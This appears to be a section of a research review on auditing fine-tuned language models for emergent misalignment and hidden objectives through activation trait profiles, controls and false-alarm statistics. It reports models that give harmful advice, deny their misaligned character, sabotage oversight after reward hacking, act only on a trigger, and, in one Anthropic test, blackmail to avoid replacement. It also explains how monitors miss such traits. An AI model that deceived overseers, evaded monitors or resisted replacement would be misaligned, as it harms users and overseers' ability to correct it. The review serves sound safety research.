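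Successful steering does not show that a feature represents good conduct, though. One of the ten features that best restored good conduct responds to grief-filled notices and expressions of remorse. Making a model sound mournful may stop it from gloating about world domination without improving its values.

The falling features, as signs of a weakened assistant persona, also fit a rival explanation. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) attributes emergent misalignment to the erosion of a model's existing safety alignment. But Wang and colleagues also tested a version of GPT-4o that had never received safety training to refuse harmful requests. It scored 7% on their misalignment measure before fine-tuning, and fine-tuning on bad advice made it about as misaligned as the safety-trained models. Losing a learned habit of refusal therefore cannot be the whole explanation, although fine-tuning could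 still have eroded this version's helpful character.

### The comparison in four open models

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, repeated the comparison with Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B. They fine-tuned each model on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice, and trained a matched control on harmless answers about the same subject. The harmful fine-tunes gave misaligned answers 17% to 35% of the time, compared with at most 0.4% for the controls.

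For each feature, the average activation in the control was subtracted from the average in the harmful fine-tune, with the same prompts given to both models. This cancels changes that any training on medical advice would cause.

Most of the 200 features that rose or fell furthest concerned things like the structure of a conversation or the presence of particular words, and had no obvious connection with harm. Among the rest, features for jailbreaks (attempts to get around a model's restrictions), sarcasm, manipulation and role-play rose in all four models, while features for refusal, empathy and the assistant's identity fell.

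The team then selected about 30 candidate features per model by reading descriptions of them. When used to steer the aligned models, 20% of the candidates produced misalignment. The strongest, a "harmful jailbreak persona" in Gemma 3, raised the misalignment rate to 62%, compared with 35% from fine-tuning on bad advice. Subtracting features from misaligned models, or restoring ones that had fallen, could lower the rate to about 1%. Three of the four effective Llama features, and one from Qwen, also appear in *Finding “misaligned persona” features in open-weight models* (2025), which used a different selection method.

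As a control, Vetter and colleagues steered with 50 random features per model from the same pool of large changes. The random features almost never produced coherent misalignment. Their highest rates averaged 0.2% or less in Llama, Qwen and Gemma 2, compared with 2.2% to 4.6% for the features the team selected for their meaning.

How far a feature had moved did not predict how well it could steer the model. So if the auditor compares A with B and finds that A's sycophancy score has risen by 5.0 and its warmth score by 3.0, sycophancy may still be the less important cause of A's new behaviour. A feature's ability to cause misalignment also did not predict its ability to remove it. The feature that best induced misalignment in Gemma 2 failed to restore good conduct across all three subjects.

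The team also searched a million web documents for the origin of these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on the stories themselves did not reliably cause emergent misalignment, but fine-tuning on question-and-answer pairs that a language model had written from the same material did. The difference may come from the question-and-answer format, which presents the harmful words as the assistant's own, or from the phrasing of text written by a language model.

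### A subspace extracted before fine-tuning

In the autoencoder experiments, researchers chose features after seeing which ones had changed in misaligned models. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Mohammed Suhail B Nadaf instead fixed the directions before training any of the fine-tunes used to test them.

The reference model was Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. For the teacher-forced comparison described earlier, one system prompt called the speaker dangerously reckless and the other called the speaker carefully cautious. For each of four subjects (medicine, finance, sports and code), Nadaf reduced the activation differences to their four main directions, which span a four-dimensional subspace. The subspaces for different subjects had an average overlap of 0.513, on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means perpendicular. Two random subspaces of this size would score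 about 0.0008.

The four subjects might have had only a writing style in common, so Nadaf built comparison subspaces from contrasts such as formal against casual and terse against florid. The style subspaces overlapped even more across subjects, at 0.801, as expected, since formal writing looks much the same in medicine and in code. The more useful measurement is the overlap between the shared persona subspace and the shared style subspace, which was 0.182, so about 82% of the persona subspace lay outside the style one. Chance would give an overlap of only about 0.002, so the two are distinct but related.

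Nadaf then fine-tuned the model on risky financial advice while removing the persona subspace from its activations. If the columns of Q are perpendicular unit vectors that span the subspace, the operation is:

h ← h − QQᵀh

In the earlier two-number example, removing the sycophancy direction (0.6, 0.8) from A's activation of (5, 5) leaves (0.8, −0.6), which has a sycophancy score of zero. Nadaf removed the subspace in this way at three layers, for every token, throughout training, and stopped removing it before testing the model. The test therefore measured what the model had learned without the subspace.

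A second experiment, without fine-tuning, added the subspace's leading direction to the original model's activations during generation, at increasing strengths. The rates of broadly misaligned answers were as follows.

| Intervention | With the persona subspace | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Remove it throughout fine-tuning | 0.0% | 27.7% without removal, 27.5% when removing a random subspace |
| Add it to the original model | 45.4% at the highest dose in the planned range | 0.0% when adding a random vector |
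| Remove it from the weight updates only | 26.6% | 26.7% without removal |

The answers remained coherent in both main experiments, so incoherence does not explain the rates. The removal also worked on a second dataset, which contained advice on extreme sports. Part of the persona subspace overlapped with the direction for the default Assistant, but excluding that part still gave a rate of 0.0%.

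Removing the subspace had much less effect once fine-tuning was complete. Removing it during generation eliminated about 36% of the misalignment (95% interval: 17% to 52%). The finished model may also express its misalignment through other directions, or removal during generation may be a weaker intervention.

The most serious limit is that the intervention did not separate broad misalignment from the narrow behaviour taught in training. On questions about finance, the share of answers that gave the bad advice also fell, from 90% to zero. Nadaf used the same alignment score to measure both, so an intervention that made every answer better would have produced this result. The intervention might also have removed the model's ability to represent a bad character.

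Removing the random subspace as a control was also probably a milder intervention than removing the persona subspace. The random subspace had the same number of directions but probably carried much less of the model's ordinary activity. Nadaf drew only one random subspace and did not test one matched for activity. All the measurements come from a single model, and because it was a finished chat model, they cannot show whether the persona subspace came from pre-training or post-training. The early trait directions that Moskvoretskii and colleagues found make a pre-training origin plausible.

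The study explains the broad effect by proposing that the model treats its training examples as evidence about their author. Someone who gives reckless financial advice is probably reckless about other things. On this account, asking for insecure code for a security class makes a difference because the request gives an innocent reason for the code. Nadaf tested the idea by calculating how the first training step would change the model's preference for misaligned answers. Insecure code shifted this preference more than the same code in an educational setting, but the difference was only about 7% of the change they had in common, and ordinary chat data shifted it in the same direction. After full training, models trained on the educational version gave misaligned answers slightly more often than those trained on the insecure version, contrary to the original finding. The evidence that the subspace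 can cause misalignment is therefore much stronger than the evidence for this explanation of why training uses it.

Earlier attempts to control such directions also had mixed results. Nadaf cites an experiment by Drake and Eberstadt in which steering away from a persona direction during training raised misalignment from 24% to 51%. Chen and colleagues found that when they penalised a trait direction during training, the model learned to represent the trait along other directions instead, so an auditor who watched only the original direction would see little change.

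### Evidence against a single villain

Two experiments suggest that fine-tuning does not simply replace the Assistant with one malicious character. If it did, a misaligned model should behave like that character fairly consistently and describe itself accordingly.

*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (Costa and Vicente, 2026) proposes that harmful fine-tuning also damages a model's ability to tell characters apart. The researchers had GPT-4.1, GPT-4o and two large Qwen models answer a 30-item questionnaire about morality while playing each of 100 characters, such as a tour guide who specialises in Himalayan plants. Each model answered every item ten times per character, on a scale from 0 to 5. The researchers compared the original models with versions trained on insecure code and matched controls trained on secure code.

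GPT-4o's answers became more extreme after training on insecure code. It chose 0 or 5 for 19% of its answers originally, 48% after training on secure code and 73% after insecure code. Its answers also varied more when it repeated an item as the same character. Across the four model families, a measure of consistency across these repeats fell by an average of 75% with insecure code and 60% with secure code, so much of the instability comes from fine-tuning itself. GPT-4o still followed instructions perfectly in a simple lookup task, and its ordinary answers remained coherent.

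A single toxic persona does not seem to explain these results. When Costa and Vicente asked the original models to play toxic characters, the models' scores for caring and fairness dropped, but those scores stayed high in the models trained on insecure code.

The researchers also recorded the activations of Qwen3-235B as it read descriptions of 1,000 characters. They summarised how many directions carried the variation between characters with the participation ratio:

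PR = (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ²

Each λᵢ is the variance along one direction. The ratio is 4 if four directions carry equal variance and 1 if one direction carries all of it. Moving every character by the same amount towards evil would leave the ratio unchanged. But at the final layer, the ratio was 10.5% lower in the insecure-code model than in the original, a fall about 7 percentage points larger than in the control. A trait profile would not show this change, because it compares averages and doesn't measure how widely characters differ from one another.

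This internal evidence is modest. Averaged over all 94 layers, the difference from the control was only half a percentage point, and the researchers trained just one model for each condition. Training on secure code also made the control less coherent, lowering Qwen3's coherence score on open questions from 99 to 46, below the insecure version's 51. The questionnaire results from GPT-4o are more convincing because both of its fine-tunes remained coherent.

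In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) tested whether harmful models identify themselves as harmful. They fine-tuned Qwen 2.5 32B Instruct on six kinds of harmful data and asked each version 350 questions, ten times each. They also showed each version pairs of descriptions, one of an aligned AI system and one of a misaligned one, and asked which it resembled more.

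| Training data | Questions with at least one harmful answer in ten | Chose the misaligned description |
|---|---|---|
| Risky finance, bad medicine, extreme sports | 87% to 93% | 96% to 100% |
| Insecure code | 65% | 0% |
| Security advice | 97% | 0% |
| Legal advice | 92% | 0% |

The first group described itself in keeping with its conduct, while the other three described themselves in ways that contradicted theirs and disowned their own harmful answers. When shown one of its harmful answers next to a harmless alternative, the insecure-code model picked the harmful one as its own only 14% of the time. Llama 3.1 70B showed a similar but weaker split. On scales from aligned to misaligned, even the models that chose the aligned description rated themselves as somewhat more misaligned than the original model rated itself.

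Weckauff and colleagues then extracted two directions from each fine-tuned model. One separated harmful answers from harmless ones, and the other separated cases where the model rated itself misaligned from cases where it rated itself aligned. The two directions were almost perpendicular in every model, including those whose conduct matched their self-description. This suggests that training can change how a model acts without changing how it describes itself to the same degree. But the directions came from very different tasks, and a task's format can change a trait direction considerably, so part of the angle may be due to the format.

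The harm directions from the models trained on medical and legal advice had a cosine similarity of at least 0.70, even though one model called itself misaligned and the other called itself aligned. An auditor could therefore find much the same harm direction whether a model acknowledges its character or denies it.

### Whether this is an objective, and whether it is hidden

The steering and projection experiments show that certain directions mediate misaligned conduct. Adding them to an ordinary model makes it misaligned, removing them reduces the misalignment, and random directions do neither. But the results don't show whether a direction represents a malicious goal, a reckless character or a taste for shocking answers, because in each case adding it would produce harmful text and removing it would prevent such text.

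Some of the results fit a loose disposition better than a single objective. In Nadaf's experiments, models trained separately on medical, financial and sports advice shifted in nearly the same direction, so the shift contains little information about what each was trained to do. The three strongest features in Gemma 2 produced different kinds of misaligned answer to the same prompt: a wish for worldwide worship, a prescription of roles for men and women, and a call for mass mobilisation. The fine-tuned models also often answered harmlessly when asked the same thing again. None of this rules out an objective, because a model can pursue one unreliably, but the conduct can be explained without one.

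A better test would change what the model believes about the consequences of its advice. Using the method of Højmark and colleagues, an auditor could train one copy of a bad-advice model on documents in which users follow its advice, and another on documents in which users do the opposite of what it recommends. If the model aims to harm users, the second copy should start giving safe advice. If it has only learned to give reckless advice, both copies should keep giving dangerous advice. Steering the original model with the toxic persona feature cannot distinguish these possibilities.

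Wang and colleagues also report that models that had learned to cheat on real coding tasks for higher reward became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight, but not broadly misaligned. This result may matter more for finding hidden objectives. Deceiving an overseer could help a model get rewards, while telling a stranger to rob a bank would not. A profile built to detect cartoonish malice might give little warning of this more purposeful conduct.

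An auditor can usually detect emergent misalignment by reading a model's answers, without access to its activations. Even at the 6% rate that Betley and colleagues found on their wider set of questions, 50 independent answers would have about a 95% chance of including a misaligned one.

The models that falsely described themselves as aligned when asked come closer to concealing their character. This may not be deliberate deception, however, if conduct and self-description are largely separate inside the model. Reading the models' other answers would still expose their character.

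Conduct is a less reliable guide when the misalignment needs a trigger. Betley and colleagues trained models to write insecure code only when the prompt contained a trigger, and the models showed broad misalignment only when the trigger was present. The comparisons described here used models whose misalignment was already visible on ordinary prompts, so they do not show that the toxic persona feature would rise in a model with a trigger when the prompt lacks it.

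## Causes of a profile difference other than a hidden objective

In the experiments on emergent misalignment, researchers knew what they had trained into each model and looked for its effect on the activations. The auditor has to work backwards from a 5.0 rise in A's sycophancy score to its cause, without having seen the training data. Many ordinary features of a fine-tune can change a trait score, and different features need different controls.

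### The shift from any narrow training

Fine-tuning on a narrow dataset tends to shift a model's activations in the same direction on every prompt, including prompts unrelated to the training data. If training adds a vector s to every activation, the score on a trait direction v changes by ⟨s, v⟩. This change is zero only when s is exactly perpendicular to v, so a shift unrelated to the trait will usually still raise or lower its score somewhat.

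Fine-tuning on harmless data can change a model's trait profile in much the same way as fine-tuning on harmful data. In *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four chat models with 7 to 9 billion weights on four datasets, for a total of 48 training runs. They tracked seven trait scores, including honesty, sycophancy and power-seeking, at the last token of 115 neutral prompts, using trait directions taken from each model before fine-tuning. A single combination of the seven scores, in which harmlessness and helpfulness fell while power-seeking rose, accounted for 78.6% of the variation over the 48 runs. In Llama and Gemma, training on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, moved the profile in almost the same direction as training on bad medical advice, but less far.

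The distance a profile moves isn't enough to identify a hidden objective either. The team trained two versions of each model on the same questions about extreme sports, one with dangerous answers and one with harmless answers written by GPT-4o. The dangerous versions gave misaligned answers 7.4% to 26.4% of the time, and the harmless ones at most 0.46%. Yet the harmless training moved Llama's profile 72% as far as the dangerous training did, and Qwen's 65% as far.

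*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) reports an even larger effect in Qwen3.5-9B. Training on 6,000 correct medical answers shifted the model's power-seeking score, and training on harmful answers instead shifted it further by about half that amount. The version trained on correct answers did not behave in a more self-interested way. An auditor who compared the harmful version with the original model would blame the harmful content for a shift that came mostly from learning to answer medical questions.

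A matched control removes this part of the difference. Write p(A), p(K) and p(R) for the scores of the suspect variant, the control and the reference model. Subtracting the control's profile difference from the suspect's gives:

[p(A) − p(R)] − [p(K) − p(R)] = p(A) − p(K)

If model A's score is 5.0 above the reference model's, and a control made with A's recipe scores 3.5 above it, only the 1.5 difference between A and the control remains to be explained. The reference model's score cancels out of that difference.

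The recipe includes the training method. *Objective Matters* (2026) compared several methods by giving fine-tuned models questionnaires about the "dark triad" of narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy. Training Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on GSM8K caused only modest shifts at small and medium amounts of training, mostly within the margin of error. With more training, scores drifted less under two methods that limit how far a model departs from its starting behaviour than under the others. These results come from questionnaires, not activations, but they suggest that an honest supplier could look suspicious if the control was trained with a method that limits drift more than the supplier's does.

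An auditor rarely has the supplier's data, so the control will be approximate. The auditor could have the reference model answer questions like those A apparently learned from, then fine-tune a copy of that model on the answers. Training the control on A's own harmless-looking outputs would be riskier, because the subliminal-learning experiments showed that a student model can acquire its teacher's trait from filtered outputs.

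Using several scores together can avoid false alarms that a single score would raise. Nghiem and colleagues built a monitor from all seven scores and tested it on datasets that were not used to fit it. It raised false alarms on 2.0% of safe checkpoints, compared with 25.5% for a monitor that used a single "evil" direction. But the seven-score monitor was fitted to labelled runs, some of them harmful. When the team refitted it on a wider set of labelled runs without the three datasets of harmful advice, it missed 7.6% of dangerous checkpoints. It missed 68% when they also removed the extreme-sports data, which was the only remaining data that had pushed all four models over the team's threshold for misalignment. An auditor looking for an unknown objective may have no similar examples to fit a monitor to.

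### Whether the Assistant moves more than other roles

An auditor can also subtract a common shift by measuring many roles. Researchers have tried this on public model organisms of emergent misalignment built from Qwen, Llama and Gemma models. They computed vectors for 48 to 200 roles in each original model and its fine-tunes, and measured how far each role had moved along the original model's Assistant Axis.

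A single average shift captured most of the change across roles, and no role moved against it. The same thing happened in a control that stayed aligned and coherent after narrow fine-tuning, so the common shift is not by itself evidence of misalignment.

How far the Assistant moved relative to the other roles was more informative:

excess = (Assistant's shift along the axis) − (median shift of all roles along the axis)

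In a hypothetical example, a harmful fine-tune moves the typical role by −3.0 and the Assistant by −5.0, so the Assistant's excess is −2.0. A harmless fine-tune moves them by −2.5 and −2.6, an excess of −0.1. In every model family the researchers tested, fine-tunes with a more negative excess gave more misaligned answers. Recomputing the excess from random halves of the list of roles changed it by only about a tenth of its typical size.

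The samples were very small, though. Each family had three to five fine-tunes, and only Qwen had enough for a meaningful significance test. In a wider grid of geometric measures, no correlation with misalignment was significant after correction for the number of tests.

Even a reliable excess could come from a new role, such as PRISM-4 in AuditBench, so one control should play a harmless character with its own name.

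### Topic and vocabulary

Trait directions come from examples, and examples that show a trait often share a subject or vocabulary, which the direction can capture too. Malicious text, for instance, mentions poison and weapons more often than ordinary text does. A model fine-tuned for a poison-control helpline could therefore score higher for malice because it often writes about overdoses, or because training has made medical emergencies more prominent in its activations regardless of the input.

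Tsatsos's probes for unsafe requests show how much of a score can come from a prompt's wording. Tsatsos compared the probes with a classifier that used only counts of short character sequences in the prompt. On XSTest, this text classifier reached an AUC of 0.728 and the probes reached at least 0.878, so the activations clearly held information that the wording did not. On OR-Bench, which other people wrote in a different way, the text classifier reached 0.640 and the probes reached 0.669 to 0.840. The margin for Llama was small enough to be noise.

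The false alarms already mentioned, on 29% to 42% of harmless OR-Bench prompts that merely sound harmful, are consistent with this. At the same default threshold, the probes flagged at most 3% of ordinary instructions, such as a request for health tips, and 59% to 81% of the prompts that OR-Bench classes as toxic. Changing the threshold would not have solved this. When Tsatsos set it to catch 90% of the unsafe prompts in XSTest, the probes caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic ones in OR-Bench.

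An auditor can check whether a trait profile reflects only the wording of responses by training a text classifier on the examples that produced the trait direction. If the classifier ranks the two models' responses as well as the projections do, the projections add little to what a reader could learn from the words. Giving both models identical text removes differences in wording, but fine-tuning may still have changed how strongly a model represents the topic.

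A stricter test uses prompts that differ in meaning but hardly at all in wording. Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* describes one such test, in which a user reports having taken a dose of Tylenol and asks for advice, and only the size of the dose changes between prompts. As the dose became life-threatening, activity in Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose along the "afraid" direction and fell along the "calm" direction. Activity along a direction that responded only to talk of medicines would have stayed about the same.

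A fine-tuned model may also score higher on a trait such as flattery because it has learned to deal with users who flatter it, even if it doesn't flatter them. A user who flatters the model and a model that flatters the user produce similar words. *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) extracts one vector by telling the model that it has a trait and another by having it respond to a user with that trait, then subtracts the second from the first. An auditor could use the resulting vector to reduce the chance of mistaking a model that has learned to deal with flattery for one that flatters.

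Training data can also produce a trait's signature in a model that hasn't yet been trained on it. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) describes models fine-tuned on wrong answers in four subjects and tested on neutral questions with eight persona vectors. The scores for dishonesty, overconfidence and Machiavellianism rose most, and they rose more when a larger share of the data was false. The researchers then ran the training data through the original model, before fine-tuning, and found that the same three traits rose with the wrongness of the data within every subject. So the profile difference looks like a trace of the training data. It may also reflect a changed disposition, since these traits match how the models misbehaved, but that match alone can't establish it.

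### Tone and length

In the example at the start, B's warmer tone raised its sycophancy score. A change in response length can also raise the score, even when the tone stays the same. Most trait profiles average over the tokens of a response, and the opening, which may greet the user or praise the question, may score differently from the rest. For example, if the first 20 tokens of every answer score 4.0 for sycophancy and all later tokens score 1.0, a 200-token answer averages 1.3 and a 40-token answer averages 2.5. A supplier who trained the model to give the shorter answers would nearly double its sycophancy score, even if the openings stayed the same.

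The auditor can prevent this by averaging over the same number of tokens in both models, or by having both process the same responses. The auditor also needs a separate control for tone, such as a model fine-tuned on ordinary answers rewritten to match A's tone. Kaplan did something similar when comparing risky and prudent financial advice. Another model wrote the prudent answers, and Kaplan matched them to the risky ones in length and tone, but warned that differences in style may remain.

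Measuring style directly also helps. Nghiem and colleagues built another monitor that replaced their seven traits with seven directions for qualities such as verbosity, formality, humour and warmth. It missed 36.9% of dangerous checkpoints, compared with 1.8% for the original traits and 43.9% for random directions. Since the style directions did only a little better than random ones, style probably wasn't the main source of the signal in those fine-tunes. But if an auditor finds that a style profile separates A from the honest fine-tunes as well as the sycophancy score does, style is the simpler explanation.

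### Prompt format and incoherence

Chat models are trained with particular markers around each turn of a conversation. If a supplier fine-tunes a variant with one set of markers and the auditor tests it with another, the variant receives text unlike its fine-tuning data. Its activations can then change a great deal, and its answers may stop making sense.

One control in the comparison of role vectors had this fault. A mismatch in format had made it incoherent but not misaligned. The researchers measured the angle between each fine-tune's own Assistant Axis and the original model's, and found that this control's axis had rotated as far as those of the misaligned models. The axis of the aligned and coherent control rotated least in its family. A large angle may therefore be a useful sign that something has gone wrong with a model, but it doesn't show what went wrong.

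Less visible faults can affect which answers are in the sample. The original Qwen3.5-9B almost never ran out of tokens before answering. After fine-tuning on correct medical advice, it did so at least once on 30% of Kaplan's test questions, and after fine-tuning on harmful advice, on 40%. An auditor who scores only completed answers would compare the original model's answers to nearly all the questions with only those the variant finished. If the variant tends to run out of tokens on difficult questions, and those questions also bring out the trait, the profile will change for that reason alone.

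To avoid mistaking the effects of a wrong format for a hidden objective, the auditor can test each variant in both the original format and the one its supplier used, and report coherence and completion rates alongside the trait scores. A control deliberately given the wrong format shows how large a difference incoherence can cause.

### Ordinary post-training

Training a pre-trained model to be an assistant changes its profile in ways that can look alarming out of context. To study emotion concepts, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write short stories about characters experiencing each of 171 emotions, then extracted a direction for each emotion from the model's activations on the stories. Post-training raised activity along directions such as "broody", "gloomy" and "reflective", and lowered it along intense ones such as "enthusiastic" and "exasperated". Anthropic stresses that these findings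 don't show whether the model feels anything.

The profile changed in much the same way on neutral and emotionally difficult questions. The shifts correlated at 0.90 across the emotions, though they were somewhat larger on the difficult questions. Post-training may have moved the model away from both gushing praise and hostility, towards a more measured manner. An auditor who had only the two profiles might instead report that the developer had made the model depressed.

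Comparing A with the finished chat model its supplier started from avoids this problem. If the supplier started from the raw pre-trained model, it is better to compare A with other assistants that trusted developers have built from the same model. Even then, companies train assistants to different specifications, and a gloomier profile could come from a decision to reduce flattery.

### Refusals that spoil the extraction

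Extracting a direction for malice requires malicious responses, which chat models often refuse to produce. *PERSONA* (2026) notes that safety training makes directly harmful traits hard to activate, though some risky personality traits can still be induced. If some of the responses meant to show malice are refusals, the direction partly represents refusal.

Let m₁ be the average activation over responses that really show the trait, m₂ the average over refusals and m₀ the average over responses without the trait. If a share r of the supposedly malicious responses are refusals, the extracted direction is:

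v = (1 − r)(m₁ − m₀) + r(m₂ − m₀)

In an example with two coordinates, malice moves the first by 5, refusal moves the second by 5, and 40% of the responses are refusals. The malice direction is then (3, 2), or about (0.83, 0.55) after scaling to length 1. A harmless fine-tune that makes the model less likely to refuse, lowering the second coordinate by 2.0, reduces the malice score by 1.1. A fine-tune that had the same effect on refusals but also raised the first coordinate by 1.0 would reduce the score by about 0.3, so a more malicious model would look slightly less malicious.

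Such a loss of refusals is common in harmless fine-tunes. In Kaplan's tests, training on correct medical advice lowered the rate at which Llama 3.1 8B refused harmful requests by 19 percentage points, and lowered Qwen's rate by 31 points with its reasoning switched off. Kaplan had not planned these comparisons and treats them as exploratory.

Filtering the responses with a judge removes most refusals. Lu and colleagues also screened whole traits, keeping a trait only if enough of the opposed prompts produced scores at least 50 points apart on the judge's scale of 0 to 100. A trait that the model mostly refuses to show would fail this test. Nghiem and colleagues read activations at the end of the prompt, before there is a response to filter, so an upcoming refusal could influence the trait direction unnoticed. An auditor using that method can still generate the responses and discard the prompts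 that led to refusals. Extracting a separate refusal direction and reporting its cosine similarity with each harmful trait's direction would also help.

### Correlated traits and many tests

Trait directions overlap, so several alarming scores are not fully independent evidence. In the models that Nghiem and colleagues studied, the directions for desirable traits had positive cosine similarities with one another, as did those for undesirable traits, while similarities between the two groups ranged from −0.20 to −0.45.

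To check whether this overlap had created the dominant pattern, the team collected the cosine similarities between directions in a matrix G and multiplied the scores by G^(−1/2), which removes the effect of the overlap. One combination of scores still accounted for 67% to 98% of the variation, depending on the model. The pattern also appeared, less strongly, in the full activations before any projection onto traits. So fine-tuning changed these models mainly in one way, and the seven scores provided far fewer than seven independent pieces of evidence.

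Correcting for overlap between directions increases the random error in the estimates, especially when the directions are close together. Isolating the part of a shift that belongs to each of two directions makes the error about 1.25 times as large if their cosine similarity is 0.6, and 3.2 times as large if it is 0.95. *Activation-Space Personality Steering* (2025) also reports that forcing personality directions to be perpendicular reduced their overlap but made steering much less effective, apparently because the shared part helps to produce the trait.

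Testing many traits also makes false alarms likely. As an illustration, take the 53 traits that Zeng and colleagues used, treat them as independent, and test each at the 5% level on a model in which nothing has changed. The chance of at least one false alarm is:

1 − 0.95⁵³ ≈ 93%

On average, 2.65 traits would appear to have changed. Real traits are correlated, so the chance of at least one appearing to have changed would be lower than if they were independent. If the list amounted to only four independent measurements, that chance would be about 19%.

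The simplest correction divides the 5% significance threshold by the number of tests, so each of the 53 traits must pass at about 0.09%. A real shift then has to be larger to count. To keep an 80% chance of detecting it, the auditor needs about 2.2 times as much independent data as for a single trait. Choosing five traits in advance requires much less extra data than measuring all 53 and looking for the important one afterwards.

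### Sampling, judges and repeated training

Two profiles of one unchanged model will differ if its responses vary from one sample to the next. Kaplan measured the equivalent noise in behaviour by having every model answer every question twice. On questions about self-interest, the share of good answers typically differed by about 3 percentage points between a model's two samples. The 95% interval for the difference excluded zero in 2 of 40 comparisons, which matches the rate of about 5% expected by chance.

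Counting paraphrases as separate questions would understate the noise. Kaplan worded each question in six ways, and answers to the six versions were similar enough to multiply the variance of a comparison by up to three. Computing the intervals by resampling whole questions, with all their paraphrases, corrected for this.

In Kaplan's main comparisons, inconsistency in the judge model's labels accounted for only 2% to 16% of the variability, and most of the rest came from randomness in the models' own answers. Asking more questions would therefore improve precision more than using a better judge. Kaplan also argues that a judge's constant bias cancels when the same judge scores a model before and after training, but this works only if the bias affects both versions equally. A judge that mislabels warmth as flattery would be biased against B and not against the original model, and asking more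 questions would not correct that. Having human raters score a sample of answers from both models could reveal this bias.

Training adds noise that can't be measured from a single fine-tune. Kaplan repeated some runs on the same data with a different random seed, which changes details such as the starting values of the adapter. On some traits, the two versions' internal scores differed by about 20% of the full shift between correct and harmful advice. Resampling the test prompts changed the scores by only 1% to 3%, so error bars based on prompts alone would be far too narrow. The 20% figure is uncertain because it comes from three pairs of runs.

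### What a flag is worth

Even a test with a fairly low error rate can produce mostly false alarms if hidden objectives are rare. Suppose 20 of 1,000 fine-tuned models have one and the profile test detects 80% of them. It will correctly flag 16 models, and its value depends on how many of the other 980 it also flags.

| False-alarm rate | Affected models flagged | Honest models flagged | Chance that a flagged model is affected |
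|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 16 | 196 | 7.5% |
| 5% | 16 | 49 | 25% |
| 1% | 16 | about 10 | 62% |

At a false-alarm rate of 20%, a flag raises the probability of a hidden objective from 2% to 7.5%, which justifies a closer look but not the conclusion that the model has one. If the false-alarm rate is reduced to 1%, the same flag is more likely to be right than wrong.

Showing that a test has a 1% false-alarm rate takes more honest fine-tunes than anyone is likely to train. If an auditor tests 20 and flags none, the true rate could still be as high as 14% (at 95% confidence). At that rate, a flagged model would have only about a one in ten chance of having a hidden objective. Ruling out a rate above 1% would take about 300 honest fine-tunes with no flags. The honest fine-tunes also need to resemble the model under suspicion, because a test that never flags mathematics tutors might often flag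 customer-service models.

A follow-up test can achieve much of the same result with less effort. If it also detects 80% of hidden objectives and wrongly flags 1% of honest models, a positive result raises the probability of a hidden objective from 7.5% to about 87%. This assumes that the two tests' errors are independent. A second trait profile would share most of the first one's weaknesses, so the follow-up should use a different kind of evidence.

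### A design that could support the inference

In a sound comparison of the auditor's three variants, the auditor writes down a few traits, whether each should rise or fall, and how large a difference would count before anyone looks at the scores. Extracting directions, choosing a layer and measuring the variants should each use a separate set of prompts, because a layer chosen for its large difference on some prompts will tend to exaggerate the difference on those prompts.

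Kaplan's experiments show why fresh questions matter. A preliminary run covered seven dimensions of behaviour and found no clear change in their overall average, but the share of good answers on self-interest fell by about 18 percentage points after harmful training. Kaplan picked this dimension for the main experiment because of its large effect, and wrote new questions to test it. The share fell by 12 points this time, so the effect was real, but the first estimate was probably too high.

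One matched control is too few, and even three give a poor estimate of how much honest fine-tunes vary. In an invented case, three honest fine-tunes raise the sycophancy score by 1.0, 2.0 and 3.0, while A raises it by 5.0, three standard deviations above the average control. If scores follow a bell curve, another honest fine-tune would still land at least this far from the average about 12% of the time. With ten controls of the same average and spread, the figure drops to about 2%. The controls should include repeated runs with different seeds, and others that reproduce A's topic, tone or role separately.

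The auditor also needs positive controls, models in which a trait is known to have changed, to find out whether the profile can detect it. Researchers have trained adapters that raise or lower each of the "Big Five" personality traits in Llama, Qwen and Gemma models. Because an adapter adds a correction BA to the original weights, they could adjust its effect by a factor α:

W = W₀ + αBA

Increasing α strengthens the trait, and a negative α reverses it. A valid agreeableness score should rise and fall with α. The researchers measured these changes with questionnaires and judge models, so testing a trait profile with the adapters would require another experiment.

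A control adapter, trained with instructions not to change any of the five traits, still made Llama more likely to apologise when a user wrongly accused it of a mistake, almost as much as the agreeableness adapter did. The same training recipe can therefore have a marked effect on sycophantic behaviour even when it targets no trait. The comparison should account for this effect, since an honest supplier's training could also produce it.

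If A still stands out, the auditor next steers it by removing the part of its activations that distinguishes it from the controls, and checks whether the suspicious behaviour declines. Steering with a random direction of equal strength provides a comparison. The auditor needs to try several strengths. When Anthropic tested whether an early version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 would blackmail someone to avoid being replaced, moderate steering towards anger made blackmail more frequent. Under strong steering, the model instead revealed the secret it could have used as leverage to the whole company. An auditor who counted only blackmail at the highest strength might have concluded that anger did not increase it.

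A behavioural follow-up can also mislead if it uses only one setting. Kaplan trained versions of Qwen3.5-9B on different mixes of correct and harmful medical answers, then tested them with and without step-by-step reasoning before the answer. The internal score in this table is the shift in power-seeking from the version trained only on correct answers, as a share of the shift at 100% harmful. The other columns give the percentage-point change in how often the model declined unneeded resources or influence.

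| Harmful share of training data | Internal power-seeking score | Good answers, reasoning off | Good answers, reasoning on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 20% | −4.7 | 0.0 |
| 50% | 49% | −15.0 | −0.9 |
| 75% | 71% | −30.4 | −1.2 |
| 90% | 94% | −36.1 | −8.7 |
| 100% | 100% | −42.9 | −12.1 |

With reasoning on, the version trained on 75% harmful answers looked as good as the one trained on correct answers. Its internal score suggested it was worse, and its answers were indeed worse with reasoning switched off. The model was apparently not planning to deceive anyone, because its written reasoning was about as well aligned as its answers. Kaplan suggests that the training, which contained no reasoning, mainly changed how the model answers without reasoning, and that the original safety training can take effect again when the model reasons.

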